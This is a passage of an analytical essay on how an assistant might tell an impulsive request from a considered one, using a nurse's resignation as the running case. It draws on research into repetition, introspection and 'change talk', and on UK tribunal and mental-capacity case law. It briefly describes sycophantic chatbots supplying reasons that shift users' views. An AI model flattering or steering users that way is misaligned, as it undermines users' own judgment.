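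A wait is informative only if the hot state ends before the wait does. One night may be long enough for anger after a row to pass, but not for a depression that lasts months. A couple who spend their 30 days having the same arguments may come back just as angry, and the office will still treat them as if they had thought it over calmly.

### When someone says it again

Some evidence supports treating repetition as a sign of commitment. Sheeran, Orbell and Trafimow (1999) measured students' intentions to study over a winter vacation at least twice, then compared them with what the students did. Intentions predicted studying much better among students whose intentions had stayed the same. Among those whose intentions had shifted, past behaviour predicted studying better than intentions did. This fits the idea that an assistant should fall back on Dana's history while her wishes are unsettled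 and rely on that history less once her wishes have stayed the same for a while.

But predicting what someone will do is different from knowing what they would endorse. A person can hold a wish for years without acting on it, as smokers often do. Sæbø and Lund (2023), in *Indexing Quit-Smoking Interest among Norwegian Smokers 2019-2021*, surveyed 1,321 smokers and found that 64 percent of the daily smokers were considering stopping at some point, but only 11 percent within the next month. Sæbø and Lund warn that strong interest in stopping may not reliably predict how many people will stop, partly because people who report little interest also make sudden attempts, which succeed about as often as planned ones.

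Thoughts of divorce follow a similar pattern. The National Divorce Decision-Making Project surveyed 3,000 married Americans aged 25 to 50 and contacted some of them again a year later. *What Are They Thinking?* (Alan Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) reports that about a quarter had thought about divorce in the previous six months, and slightly more had thought about it earlier but not recently. Some had only occasional, mild doubts, while others had thought about it seriously for a long time. By the follow-up, many people's thinking had changed, with some no longer considering divorce and others starting to.

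A spouse who tells an assistant that she is thinking of leaving has therefore expressed a thought that many married people could express, and that often passes. She may still mean it, and may have good reason to act on it.

Even an actual separation is often temporary. Halpern-Meekin, Manning and colleagues (2013) studied Americans in their late teens and early twenties who had recently been in a relationship, and 44 percent had broken up with a partner and got back together. Vennum and colleagues (2014) found that over a third of cohabiting people and a fifth of married people had separated and reunited at least once in their current relationship. These findings suggest that a message ending a relationship may be less final than it sounds. However, the second study's figures cover only people who were together at the time, so they leave out couples who had separated for good.

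After three break-ups and three reunions, an assistant might reasonably expect a fourth reunion, but the pattern doesn't show which decisions were impulsive. A man may leave each time after weeks of thought and return because he is lonely on a Saturday night. People who leave violent partners often go back more than once before they leave for good, sometimes out of fear or because they have nowhere else to live. An assistant that dismissed the fifth attempt because the first four had failed would let someone down when they badly needed help.

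Retractions need the same scrutiny as requests, because a person can abandon a considered decision on impulse. Lund and Lund cite estimates that smokers need between 6 and 30 attempts on average to stop for good. Often the decision to stop is calm and considered, and the smoker gives it up in the hot state of craving. If Dana withdraws her letter on Thursday morning, her anger may have passed, or she may have become scared about the rent.

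### Settled views, rumination and renewed complaints

Suppose Dana mentions resigning eight times in two months. This could be a settled view, but it could also be rumination, which the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema described as repeatedly dwelling on one's distress and its causes and consequences without doing anything about them. Someone who ruminates can spend more time on a question than someone who decides it, so thinking about resigning for a long time doesn't show that Dana has reached a conclusion.

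The content of the eight conversations would help more than their number. If Dana has a settled view, she can take the decision for granted in the later conversations and discuss her notice period, her pension, or which colleagues to tell first. If she is ruminating, the eighth conversation may be much like the first, with the same humiliation and the same unanswered question about why her manager dislikes her. The distinction isn't perfect, because people with a settled wish to leave will also repeat themselves if they're stuck because they can't afford to go.

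A user may repeat a request because the same trigger keeps recurring. Dana asks for a resignation letter on the nights after a shift with her manager, but never mentions it during the fortnight when the manager is on holiday. Because her requests share a cause, the later ones add little evidence that her decision is settled, but they are still evidence about the job. If the manager works every week, her wish to leave may be a sensible response to a problem that will continue. She might be happy to stay in nursing if she moved to a different ward, so it would be worth asking her about that before helping her leave the profession.

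### Which patterns carry information

A repeated request is most useful as evidence when the user makes it unprompted, on an ordinary day, after the likely hot state has had time to end. If Dana brings up her resignation on a quiet Sunday three weeks later, while planning something else, few passing moods would explain it. The evidence is stronger if she has since done something that took effort and that anger alone would not have sustained, such as applying for other jobs or working out a budget. A request that stays the same across several moods also counts for more than one that appears only in the mood that started it.

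Ten requests on the same night should count as little more than one, however firm they sound. The assistant can learn little from how quickly Dana replies or how many hours she has spent thinking unless it knows why she was fast or slow. Completing a waiting period is reasonable evidence that her decision is settled if she was calm for part of it, but abandoning one means little if coming back was difficult.

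Mentioning a decision only once is weaker evidence of an impulse than it seems. The woman whose cigarettes stopped tasting of anything would have had nothing to repeat, and other people who have made up their minds may see no reason to tell an assistant twice.

All of this takes time to observe, and some decisions can't wait. If Dana has an offer from another hospital that expires at nine the next morning, she would lose it by waiting three weeks. The assistant then has to rely on what she writes that night, including the reasons she gives.

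## What do a user's stated reasons and wording reveal?

If Dana has to answer another hospital by nine in the morning, the assistant has little to judge by besides the reasons she gives in her message and the way she writes it. But people are often wrong about why they want something, and wording shows distress more clearly than it shows a decision.

### Do people know why they want things?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they often rely on shared theories about what makes people act instead of reporting the real causes. For example, "I left because of the pay" sounds right because bad pay is a familiar reason to leave. Hixon and Swann (1993) concluded that critics had managed to qualify this claim but not to dismiss it.

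Wilson later studied what happens when people try to work out their reasons. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had 43 students rate five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest answered questions about their studies. Everyone could then take a poster home. Of the students who had analysed their reasons, 14 of 22 took a painting, compared with 20 of 21 in the other group. About three and a half weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

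The likely explanation is that it is easier to say what is good about a funny cat poster than about a Monet. Students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely followed the reasons they gave. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the students' usual tastes returned over the following weeks. When they chose, the students who gave reasons liked their posters as much as the other students did, so they had no sign that anything was wrong.

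Analysing reasons can also change how people feel about a partner. Wilson and Dolores Kraft asked students to explain why their dating relationships were going the way they were, and the students' attitudes shifted in the direction of the reasons they gave. According to Wilson and colleagues, doing this four times changed attitudes about as much as doing it once. *Introspection on Romantic Relation Generates Attitudinal Change* (2013) also reports a change, but in only 24 people.

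Writing about feelings may work differently. In *How Do I Love Thee*, Slatcher and Pennebaker asked one partner from each of 86 dating couples to write for three days about either their deepest thoughts and feelings about the relationship or their daily activities. Those who wrote about the relationship were more likely to still be dating afterwards. Wilson and colleagues likewise say that paying attention to a feeling doesn't disrupt attitudes the way trying to explain it does.

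So if the assistant asks Dana why she wants to leave, the question may change what she wants. She might mention her pay because it is easy to put into words, then talk herself into believing that a rise would solve the problem. In the poster experiment, the effects were strongest among students who had taken few art courses. Dana knows her ward well, so her opinion of it may be fairly stable, but she knows much less about being unemployed.

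People can even explain choices they never made, a result known as choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed about a quarter of these switches. In the rest, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, sometimes praising a detail that the face they had chosen did not have.

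Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tried something similar with political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given in a survey, and participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had also asked to argue for the answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result.

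Dana would presumably notice if someone swapped her resignation for a request to stay. But her reasons can be useful even if she is wrong about what is driving her. Suppose she says she wants to leave because the ward is short of nurses, when in fact the row upset her. The ward may still be short of nurses, and that may still be a good reason to go. An assistant can't check what caused her wish, but it may be able to check the staffing against the rotas she has planned with it. Reflective endorsement also depends on whether she would accept the reason when calm, not on whether it started the wish. (The reverse also happens, as in Arpaly's case of the student who had good reasons to quit but never stated them.)

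### What commitment sounds like

Some of the best evidence that words predict behaviour comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that tries to strengthen a client's own reasons for changing. Researchers call statements in favour of change "change talk" and statements against it "sustain talk". In *Client commitment language during motivational interviewing predicts drug use outcomes*, Amrhein and colleagues (2003) coded videotaped interviews with 84 people who misused drugs. They separated commitment from desire, ability, need, readiness and reasons, and rated the strength of each statement. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* gives examples from this scheme. "I want to cut back on using marijuana" expresses a desire, while "I swear I will never use marijuana" expresses commitment.

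Stronger commitment predicted less drug use. How commitment rose or fell during the interview also differed between people who later stayed off drugs and those who struggled. By this scheme, "I'm handing it in on Friday" is better evidence of what Dana will do than "I can't stand this place," which predicts little.

Later results were less clear. *A meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process* (2018) covered 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Change talk on its own did not significantly predict the outcome, but more sustain talk was correlated with a worse outcome (r = 0.19). *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises evidence that change talk did predict behaviour when measured as a share of change talk and sustain talk combined.

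*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study by Baer and colleagues of 54 recordings of homeless adolescents who drank or took drugs. The study found no link between commitment language and outcomes. The adolescents said they didn't want to change, or couldn't, only about once every eight minutes, but these statements strongly predicted less abstinence. So if Dana asks for the letter and keeps adding that she would miss her patients, the assistant should take these remarks seriously, even if they are few.

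A correlation of 0.19 is weak evidence about one person. Suppose half of all clients do well, and clients are split evenly into those who use more sustain talk and those who use less. About 60 percent of those who use less do well, compared with about 40 percent of those who use more, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If the same ratio applied to resignations, a message with few arguments for staying would raise the probability that Dana has made a considered change of mind from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

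Even this may overstate how much the wording reveals when a message is written in a rage. An angry person can write "I swear I'm never setting foot in there again" in seconds, and it would score very high for commitment. These studies also measured what people did later, not whether they were glad they did it.

What people say also depends on how the other speaker talks to them. When counsellors advised, confronted or directed clients, the clients produced more sustain talk (arguments against changing) but no more change talk (arguments for it). By analogy, if an assistant urges Dana to stay, she may argue harder for leaving, and the assistant may then mistake those arguments for a settled view.

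Language models could do this kind of coding automatically. *A Change Talk Model for Abstinence* applies a classifier to online chats between gamblers, which resemble an assistant's records more than taped counselling does. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (2026) uses language and audio models, but tests them on only five counselling sessions. Even if a model sorted sentences correctly, it would still be unclear what they reveal. Kuerbis, Houser and colleagues point out in *The relationship between in-session commitment language and daily self-reported commitment* that researchers have not yet established how change talk relates to other measures of motivation.

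### Language before a breakup or a resignation

People's language can also change before they announce a decision. In *Evidence of an impending breakup may exist in everyday conversation*, Seraj, Pennebaker and Blackburn (2021) studied 6,803 Reddit users who had posted about a breakup. They analysed more than a million posts from up to a year before and after it, including posts about sport, cooking and travel. Up to three months before the breakup, people began to use "I" more often and to write less formally and analytically, with fewer articles such as "the" and "a". For most people, the changes lasted until about six months afterwards.

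Seraj and colleagues say that these changes came before people had consciously decided to end the relationship. But according to UT Austin News' *Use of Pronouns May Show Signs of an Impending Breakup* (2021), the language changed whether a person was leaving or being left. Someone about to be left hasn't decided to part, so the pattern can't be a sign of that decision. It more likely reflects strain in the relationship. People going through a divorce showed similar changes, as did people facing upheavals unrelated to relationships, though more weakly.

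Everyone in the study had been through a breakup, so it can't show how often the same changes come and go without one. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 people will break up in the next three months, and the pattern appears in 60 percent of them and 20 percent of the others. That means 30 people who show the pattern will break up and 190 won't. Someone who shows it therefore has about a 14 percent chance of a breakup, which is well above the original 5 percent but far too low to treat a message ending a relationship as expected.

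*Sadness and Anxiety Language in Reddit Messages Before and After Quitting* (Ireland, Iserman and Adams, 2023) compared 5,134 people who had written about quitting a job with users who had similar posting histories. It covered the year before and the year after the announcement, excluding the week of the announcement. The people who quit used more words for sadness and anxiety. But when the researchers read especially sad posts from the months before quitting, they found that most were about private grief, such as the loss of a partner or a pet. An assistant that noticed Dana's sadness in November might therefore connect it to her job when the cause was a death in the family.

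Differences between groups can also be real but too small to classify one person. *Linguistic Analysis of Online Domestic Violence Testimonies in the Context of COVID-19* found that people who had left abusive partners used more words of insight than people who had stayed, with a standardised difference of 0.30. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who left would score higher than a randomly chosen person who stayed about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Leaving may also have produced some of the insight.

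The absence of warning signs proves little. In *Inspecting Vulnerability to Depression From Social Media Affect*, 77 people told researchers they had been through a stressful event, but only about a tenth of them had mentioned it on the Chinese platform Weibo. People tend to present themselves in a good light on social media, and may do so less in a private chat. Still, Dana's silence about her job is only weak evidence that she was happy in it.

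An assistant has the advantage of being able to compare Dana's message with her earlier ones. If she normally writes in clipped sentences, a clipped message at 1 a.m. is not unusual for her. But this comparison requires her original words, because a stored note that she "likes her ward" does not preserve her use of pronouns and articles, which is what changed in the Reddit studies.

### Can a model tell that Dana is furious?

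Researchers usually test emotion detection by checking whether a model agrees with human readers. GoEmotions, a dataset that Google researchers released in 2020, contains 58,000 Reddit comments that readers labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. The model published with it had an average F1 score of 0.46. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that matched the readers' with the share of the readers' labels that the model found. The model scored 0.86 on gratitude, which people often express by writing "thanks", and 0 on grief, which had few examples in the data.

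Today's language models are far more capable and can presumably recognise open fury about as well as a friend would. But even a perfect score on this kind of test would mean only that a model agrees with other readers, who don't know what the writer felt. "Please prepare a letter of resignation, effective immediately" might come from someone calm or someone too angry to say more. A text chat also lacks tone of voice, which software for coding counselling sessions can use.

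Word counts have a similar weakness. The tool that Ireland and colleagues used to measure sadness accounts for negation and emphasis, so it scores "not really happy" differently from "NOT happy!", but they warn that a word can still express different emotions in different communities. A nurse who calls every shift "a nightmare" may mean only that it was busy.

### Two versions of Dana's message

Suppose Dana writes that her manager humiliated her in front of the team, that she won't take it, and that she wants the letter now. Everything in her message is about the last few hours.

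In a second version, she writes that the night shift has been two nurses short since the spring and that she has complained three times. She had stayed to finish her wound-care certificate, but the hospital has cancelled the course. She has three months' savings and agency work from January. After tonight's row, she wants to give notice. The rotas she planned with the assistant show the staffing gaps, and she mentioned the certificate in October.

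The second message is better evidence of a considered change of mind because most of it was true last week and will still be true on Sunday. She also mentions money, has a plan, and answers her own earlier reason for staying. But each of these features can mislead:

| Feature of the message | How an impulse can have it | How a considered change can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from before tonight | Dana is angry and goes back over old grievances, which almost any job provides | Her manager told her tonight to falsify a chart, and that is enough |
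| Awareness of the costs | She can list them, but they have stopped mattering to her for the night | She weighed them weeks ago and sees no need to explain |
| A plan for afterwards | She made it up in ten minutes | She feels unsafe at work and has to leave first |
| An answer to her earlier reasons | The assistant has just quoted those reasons, and she argues well | Her values have changed, and the old reasons no longer matter to her |

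A plan is stronger evidence if part of it predates the row, such as an email to the agency in November. The most informative feature may be an unprompted explanation of why Dana's earlier reason for staying no longer holds. To give one, she has to remember that reason, and intense anger narrows attention to the present. This is an inference from how anger works, and none of the studies above tested it.

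Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 percent of people with a considered change of mind would write something like the second message, and 20 percent of people acting on an impulse would. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a 20 percent probability of a considered change rises to about 43 percent. An impulse is still slightly more likely. If everyone else writes something like the first message, that message has a ratio of 40 to 80 and lowers the probability of a considered change from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

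The assistant should not count the four features as four separate pieces of evidence, because someone who writes long, orderly messages will tend to include all of them, and someone typing on a phone in the car park may include none. The assistant could ask the second person what has been happening at work and whether anything is arranged for January. Both questions are about facts, so they are less likely than "why?" to prompt an invented explanation.

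### When the reasons come from a chatbot

Resignation letters often say that the writer has decided "after careful consideration". If Dana asks the assistant for a letter and it includes this phrase, the phrase doesn't show how carefully she has thought about resigning. But if the assistant later searches its chat history, it may find the phrase in a letter signed with her name and mistake it for her own description of how she decided.

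The same can happen with her reasons. Dana says she wants to leave, and the assistant suggests burnout, poor management and a lack of prospects. A week later she gives the same reasons herself. They may accurately describe what she already felt but hadn't put into words. But Wilson's experiments suggest that people can adopt an attitude because the reasons for it come easily to mind, and a chatbot can supply plausible reasons for almost anything. A chatbot prone to sycophancy would mostly supply reasons for whatever Dana already seemed to want.

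Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The influence on Dana could be smaller, because most people know their own jobs better than they know the effects of social media on society. But she has used her assistant for nine months and might trust it more.

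Dana could also draft her message with a different chatbot and paste it in. The message would then lack her usual pronouns and sentence lengths, and the chatbot might have written the tidy list of costs and plans. An abrupt change in her style would suggest, but not prove, that the reasons aren't hers. She may have held them for months and wanted help putting them clearly, as someone writing in a second language might.

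A person can adopt someone else's reason as their own. If Dana's sister points out that the ward has made her miserable, and Dana thinks it over and agrees, the reason is now Dana's too. She can adopt an assistant's suggestion in the same way. But when she repeats the suggestion, the assistant can't count that as independent support for what it said. If it still has the full conversation, it can check which of them first used the word "burnout".

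## How do courts and clinicians decide whether a decision was meant?

People resigned in anger and regretted it long before AI assistants existed. If an English employer holds an employee to such a resignation and the employee objects, a tribunal may have to decide whether it counted. Doctors face a similar question when a patient makes a choice that seems out of character.

### Three resignations in just over two weeks

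The fullest account of the English law is in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023). Omar supervised sessions at a legal advice centre. According to his employer, he first resigned on 3 February 2020, after a letter about his timekeeping. His line manager told him to calm down and refused to accept his resignation. Two days later he lost his temper about something else, gave a month's notice and got the same answer. On 19 February, when his line manager asked about his holiday dates, he swore at her and resigned. This time, the employer said, she accepted.

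That afternoon the two of them met the chief executive. Omar explained that he had "blown up" under pressure, partly because he was helping his father care for his mother, who had dementia. He said they agreed at the end of the meeting that he and his manager could keep working together. The employer said they had only discussed working together until his notice ran out. On 21 February the chief executive told him that his manager could not work with him and that his resignation would stand. Omar agreed to confirm it in writing. Two days later he emailed to retract it instead, saying he had resigned in the heat of the moment, but the employer refused.

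An employment tribunal sided with the employer because Omar's words were clear, he was intelligent and experienced, and he had sat through two meetings without retracting them. On appeal, Judge Stout ruled that the tribunal had failed to establish most of what mattered, including what he said that morning, how he appeared, and how either meeting had gone. She called the case finely balanced and sent it back for a new hearing, whose result does not seem to have been published.

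The earlier resignations are the closest thing in the case to a user history. Judge Stout held that the new tribunal must take them into account, but she did not say which side they supported. Perhaps Omar had never meant to leave, and didn't mean it the third time either. Or perhaps he meant it every time, and his employer twice let him change his mind. Hugh Collins, writing on the UK Labour Law Blog, thinks the manager ignored the first two because she didn't believe he really intended to go. But that is the manager's interpretation, and the fact that he resigned and stayed fits both explanations. An assistant that had drafted two earlier letters for Dana, neither of which she sent, would have the same difficulty.

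### What a bystander would have thought

Judge Stout reviewed cases going back to 1977 and drew fourteen principles from them. The central question is how a reasonable bystander, in the position of the person who heard the words, would have understood them. This imaginary bystander knows whatever the two sides knew or ought to have known, which in Omar's case included the earlier resignations.

It must be apparent to the bystander that the employee used words that amount to resigning or giving notice now. Announcing a plan to resign later is not enough. It must also be apparent that the resignation was "really intended", meaning that the employee appeared genuinely to intend it and to be in their right mind.

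An employee's private intention doesn't count unless they told the employer. Omar had accepted that he intended his words as a resignation, and the employer argued that this ended the case. Judge Stout disagreed. Her answer makes sense because angry people usually do intend what they say while they are saying it. If sincerity at that moment were enough, almost every outburst would be binding. The employer's understanding is evidence but can't settle the matter either, partly because a manager who wanted to get rid of someone could otherwise seize on a careless sentence.

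A resignation can be foolish and still count as meant. Some older judgments ask whether the decision was "conscious and rational", and Judge Stout explains that "rational" here does not mean reasonable. Anger does not settle the question either, since courts have let some people take back what they said in anger and held others to it.

The bystander judges the words as they appeared when the employee spoke. Later events matter only for what they reveal about that moment. If someone storms out but turns up for the next shift as usual, that suggests they never meant to leave. A retraction three weeks later looks more like a change of mind. There is no fixed cut-off, but later evidence is generally less useful.

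A 1983 case, Barclay v City of Glasgow District Council, shows how much the bystander may need to know. Barclay, a parks worker with a mental disability, had a row with his manager and demanded his "books", then a common way to resign. The next day the council had him sign a blank form, and on Monday he came to work as usual. The appeal judges accepted that he might have meant to resign at the time, but ruled in his favour because the council should have checked whether he understood what he was doing, and a reasonable employer would have consulted one of his sisters.

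### A fine line between two kinds of regret

A resignation doesn't need the employer's acceptance, and the employee can't withdraw it without the employer's agreement. So a tribunal has to distinguish employees who never really intended to resign from those who did and then changed their minds. Judge Stout calls this distinction very fine. Even the employees who won such cases probably meant their words in the ordinary sense, since they didn't speak by accident and felt strongly at the time.

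In Willoughby v CF Capital (2011), the Court of Appeal explained that a cooling-off period gives an employee the opportunity to satisfy the employer that "his mind was not in tune with his words" when he resigned. It is not a chance to withdraw the resignation. An employee who never meant to resign and one who meant it but now regrets it may send the same email the next morning. The difference still matters, because employers could not safely hire replacements if regret alone cancelled a resignation.

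Denham v United Glass shows how harsh this can be. In March 1997 an employee who was stressed and depressed gave a supervisor a letter of resignation. The employee had second thoughts over the weekend and told the supervisor before the personnel department had read the letter. The appeal judges held that the resignation stood, because the letter was unambiguous and the employee's depression didn't show that it was unintended. They still thought it "singularly unfortunate" that the employer would not take the employee back.

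In Martin v Yeoman Aggregates (1983), a director sacked a transport manager during a row over a wrong spare part. Within minutes he calmed down and replaced the dismissal with a two-day suspension, and the appeal judges allowed this. Judge Stout could find no principled reason why the director should be allowed to recant and the depressed employee should not. She concluded that the judges in Martin were wrong to speak of a right to recant, and that the dismissal was ineffective only if the director had not really intended it when he spoke.

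The same rules cover speech and writing, but a letter normally suggests more thought. In a Scottish case from the 1980s, Greater Glasgow Health Board v Mackay, an employee told her superior during a row that she was leaving, then wrote a well-expressed letter of resignation. She asked to withdraw it three weeks later, but lost her case, largely because of the letter.

An assistant weakens this evidence because Dana can produce a calm, well-expressed letter in ten seconds without becoming any calmer herself. If she had shouted her resignation across the ward, a tribunal would consider how she looked and sounded. Once the assistant has rewritten her anger as two polite paragraphs, her manager may see no reason to question whether she meant it. Tribunals may eventually learn to give less weight to good prose, but until then, the assistant's help could make an impulsive resignation harder to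 undo.

Willoughby also shows that "really intended" is a lower standard than a considered change of mind. Ms Willoughby's employer wrongly expected her to accept self-employment and sent her a letter ending her contract. When she objected, it tried to withdraw the letter. The Court of Appeal ruled that the notice stood, because the employer had been mistaken about her wishes but had fully intended to send it. By the same reasoning, if Dana calmly resigns because she has misread an email about ward closures, her resignation will probably stand, even though she misunderstood the relevant facts.

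### Is it enough to ask "are you sure?"

In *Tony Nixon v Burslem Snooker Hall Ltd*, heard in November 2025, an Employment Tribunal judge applied the principles from Omar to a snooker hall manager. The owner had noticed a payment of about £111 on the company card and learnt that Nixon's partner had used it. Nixon felt accused of theft and said on the phone that he was handing in his keys. The owner asked whether he was sure, and he said yes, but he still worked to the end of his shift. When the owner texted that night about returning the keys, Nixon replied, "so you don't want me to stay then".

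The judge decided that Nixon had made a considered decision because he had confirmed it when asked, and that the text message showed only second thoughts. This reasoning relies heavily on one word from an angry man. As an invented example, suppose that 95 percent of people with a considered change of mind would say yes to "are you sure?" during the same call, and so would 85 percent of people acting on an impulse. A yes would then raise a 20 percent probability of a considered change to only about 22 percent. The judge also relied on his findings that Nixon had not lost control of his emotions and had probably been thinking of leaving since the owner brought in a man Nixon saw as his replacement.

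Asking a worker whether she meant to resign can matter in law, even if her answer proves little. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Impact Recruitment Services Ltd v Korpysa* (2025) concerns a warehouse worker whose agency wrongly believed that she had resigned during a phone call in which nobody lost their temper. The appeal judge held that such a genuine mistake can be a fair reason for a dismissal, but that a tribunal may need to ask whether the employer took the steps any reasonable employer would have taken to find out if the worker had resigned. No particular check is compulsory in every case.

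### Out of character is a reason to look closer

Tribunals ask whether someone meant to resign. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, addresses the prior question of whether a person can make a particular decision at all. Under the Act, people lack capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. People are presumed to have capacity, and anyone who claims that a person lacks it must prove so on the balance of probabilities.

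An unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity. The Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Code of Practice* (2007) gives the fictional example of Mr Garvey, who has a history of mental health problems and wants to spend £2,000 of his savings on a camper van and tour Scotland for six months. His nurse worries that he will miss treatment. When they talk it through, it is clear that he understands the risk and thinks a break will do him good, so the decision is his to make.

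But the code also lists decisions that may cause concern, including an unwise decision that is "obviously irrational or out of character". Such a decision doesn't establish incapacity, but it may call for further investigation that takes the person's past choices into account. The investigator might ask whether the person has developed an illness, is under pressure from someone, or needs more information.

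The code's example is Cyril, an elderly man with early signs of dementia who spends nearly £300 on fish from a door-to-door salesman. He has always liked fish and has bought it this way before, but he used to be careful with money. His daughter looks for evidence beyond this one purchase before concluding that he can no longer manage his affairs. She finds that he has overpaid his cleaner several times and can't account for some payments from his savings. She uses the legal authority he had given her only after finding this, and she still leaves him enough money for everyday needs.

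Cyril's history is useful because it lets his daughter compare his spending now with his spending in the past and check whether the fish was a single lapse. An assistant could do the same with some of Dana's habits, but it has no record of earlier resignations to compare with this one.

Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen (2025) note in *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* that the government has never updated the code, and they list the parts that are most obviously out of date. Their list does not include the passage about out-of-character decisions, but it does include the instruction to begin by asking whether the person has an impairment. The Supreme Court has since reversed the order, so an assessor must first ask whether the person can make the decision and, if not, then ask why. This protects people like Mr Garvey, whose diagnosis might otherwise influence the rest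 of the assessment.

Courts have also widened what counts as being unable to communicate a decision. According to Ruck Keene and colleagues, it now includes being unable to express a stable preference, because an assessor then cannot know the person's real choice. Ordinary wavering does not meet this standard, so if Dana asks to resign on Monday and to stay on Tuesday, she may just be undecided.

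### A choice that fitted the person

Evidence about character can also support a decision that appals other people. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015) summarises the case of a woman known as C, who refused kidney dialysis after a suicide attempt. She would almost certainly die without dialysis and would probably live with it, though there was a growing chance that she would need it for the rest of her life. Two experienced psychiatrists thought she lacked capacity, but her two elder daughters thought she had it.

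The hospital accepted that C could understand and retain the information and communicate her choice, but argued that she could not use and weigh the fact that her outlook was good. Mr Justice MacDonald found that she had weighed it and had given more weight to other things, including her fear of lifelong treatment and of growing old, and her belief that she had lost her "sparkle". She was entitled to decide how much each consideration should count, as long as she was able to consider it.

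The judge's view of her life helped explain the refusal. Morr & Co's *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and Anor* quotes his description of a woman who lived on her own terms, often decided impulsively and placed great value on youth and beauty. Her refusal might have looked like a symptom to someone who knew only the medical facts, but her daughters saw it as in character. The judge concluded that she was entitled to decide "in keeping with her own personality and system of values".

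Consistency with her past did not prove that she was well. The judge said it was hard to tell whether the evidence showed a personality disorder or just the thinking of a stubborn, strong-willed person. A lifelong disorder would also make someone behave consistently. The law doesn't require consistency either. A woman who had always feared death could still refuse dialysis, though her doctors would probably ask more questions.

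The ruling left C's doctors free to keep trying to persuade her. 39 Essex Chambers reports that she died some days after the hearing, before the judge published his reasons. He acknowledged that the case was finely balanced and that others could reasonably have read the evidence differently.

### When the hot state lasts for weeks

Bipolar disorder is a particularly hard case because a manic episode can lead someone to suddenly resign or leave a partner without showing any distress. During an episode, the person's mood is unusually high or irritable and they have unusually high energy. They usually need little sleep and may make large, risky plans. The standard diagnostic definition requires an episode to last at least a week, unless the person needs hospital treatment sooner. Episodes can last for months.

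Suppose Dana has bipolar disorder and is becoming manic. She tells the assistant that she has never felt better and is leaving to open a chain of private clinics. She has slept three hours a night since Sunday. She asks for the resignation letter on Wednesday, again on Saturday, and again the following week, each time with a longer business plan. She shows most of the signs of a considered decision. She isn't angry, she repeats the request over many days, she has thought about money, and she can explain why her old reasons for staying no longer hold. If people in a manic episode repeat a request after a week as often as people who have changed their minds, the likelihood ratio of a repetition is 1, and waiting a week doesn't help the assistant tell the two groups apart.

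Her sleep and the pace of her messages would be better clues, and an assistant could notice some of them. But a nurse on night shifts also writes at 4 a.m., and a person starting a business may well be excited about it. People with the diagnosis also leave bad jobs and marriages for good reasons, so treating each of their bold decisions as a symptom would be insulting and often wrong.

The capacity code advises waiting, where practical, if someone's capacity is likely to improve soon, for example after treatment for depression or a psychotic episode. The same reasoning applies to mania. But an employer may not know that the person is ill. Under the principles in Omar, Dana's resignation would probably stand if her letter was clear and her manager had no reason to suspect she was ill.

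Some people try to prepare for this with a self-binding directive. While they are well, they write down the signs that an episode is starting and ask clinicians to treat them when those signs appear, even if they refuse at the time. Dana's might read, "If I sleep under four hours for three nights and start talking about quitting, call my sister and my psychiatrist, and don't believe me when I say I'm fine." Philosophers also call these Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, though a judge still has to authorise compulsory treatment. In England and Wales, people can refuse some treatments in advance in a legally binding way, but they can't oblige doctors to treat them against their later wishes.

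Many people with the diagnosis like the idea, often because they know their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Others reject it. They may doubt it would work in practice, see compulsory treatment as a threat to their rights, or regard what they think during an episode as valid too.

The views of people who have had such episodes are much better evidence than an outsider's guess about which self is the real one. But people who favour a directive are presumably judging their manic selves while well, and the empathy gap may affect that judgment too, although many of them have been through several episodes and have seen the damage afterwards. The risks of a new power to compel treatment would also fall unequally, since hospitals in England detain Black people at several times the rate of white people.

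The most serious objection is that, to prevent a ruinous resignation letter, a directive has to take effect early, when the person may still be able to understand and weigh the decision. If she can, clinicians would be overriding someone with capacity, which the judge in C's case said the court had no power to do. But if they wait until she clearly lacks capacity, she may already have resigned.

A directive can also become out of date. Dana might change her mind about it while she is well, and her psychiatrist could mistake this for the first symptom. The people who watch for the signs may also have their own interests. A husband whose wife says she is leaving him is likely to notice that she has stopped sleeping, but he also has a strong motive to believe she is ill. A directive could reduce this risk by naming two people who must agree, or by asking for a medical assessment, before anyone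 acts on it.

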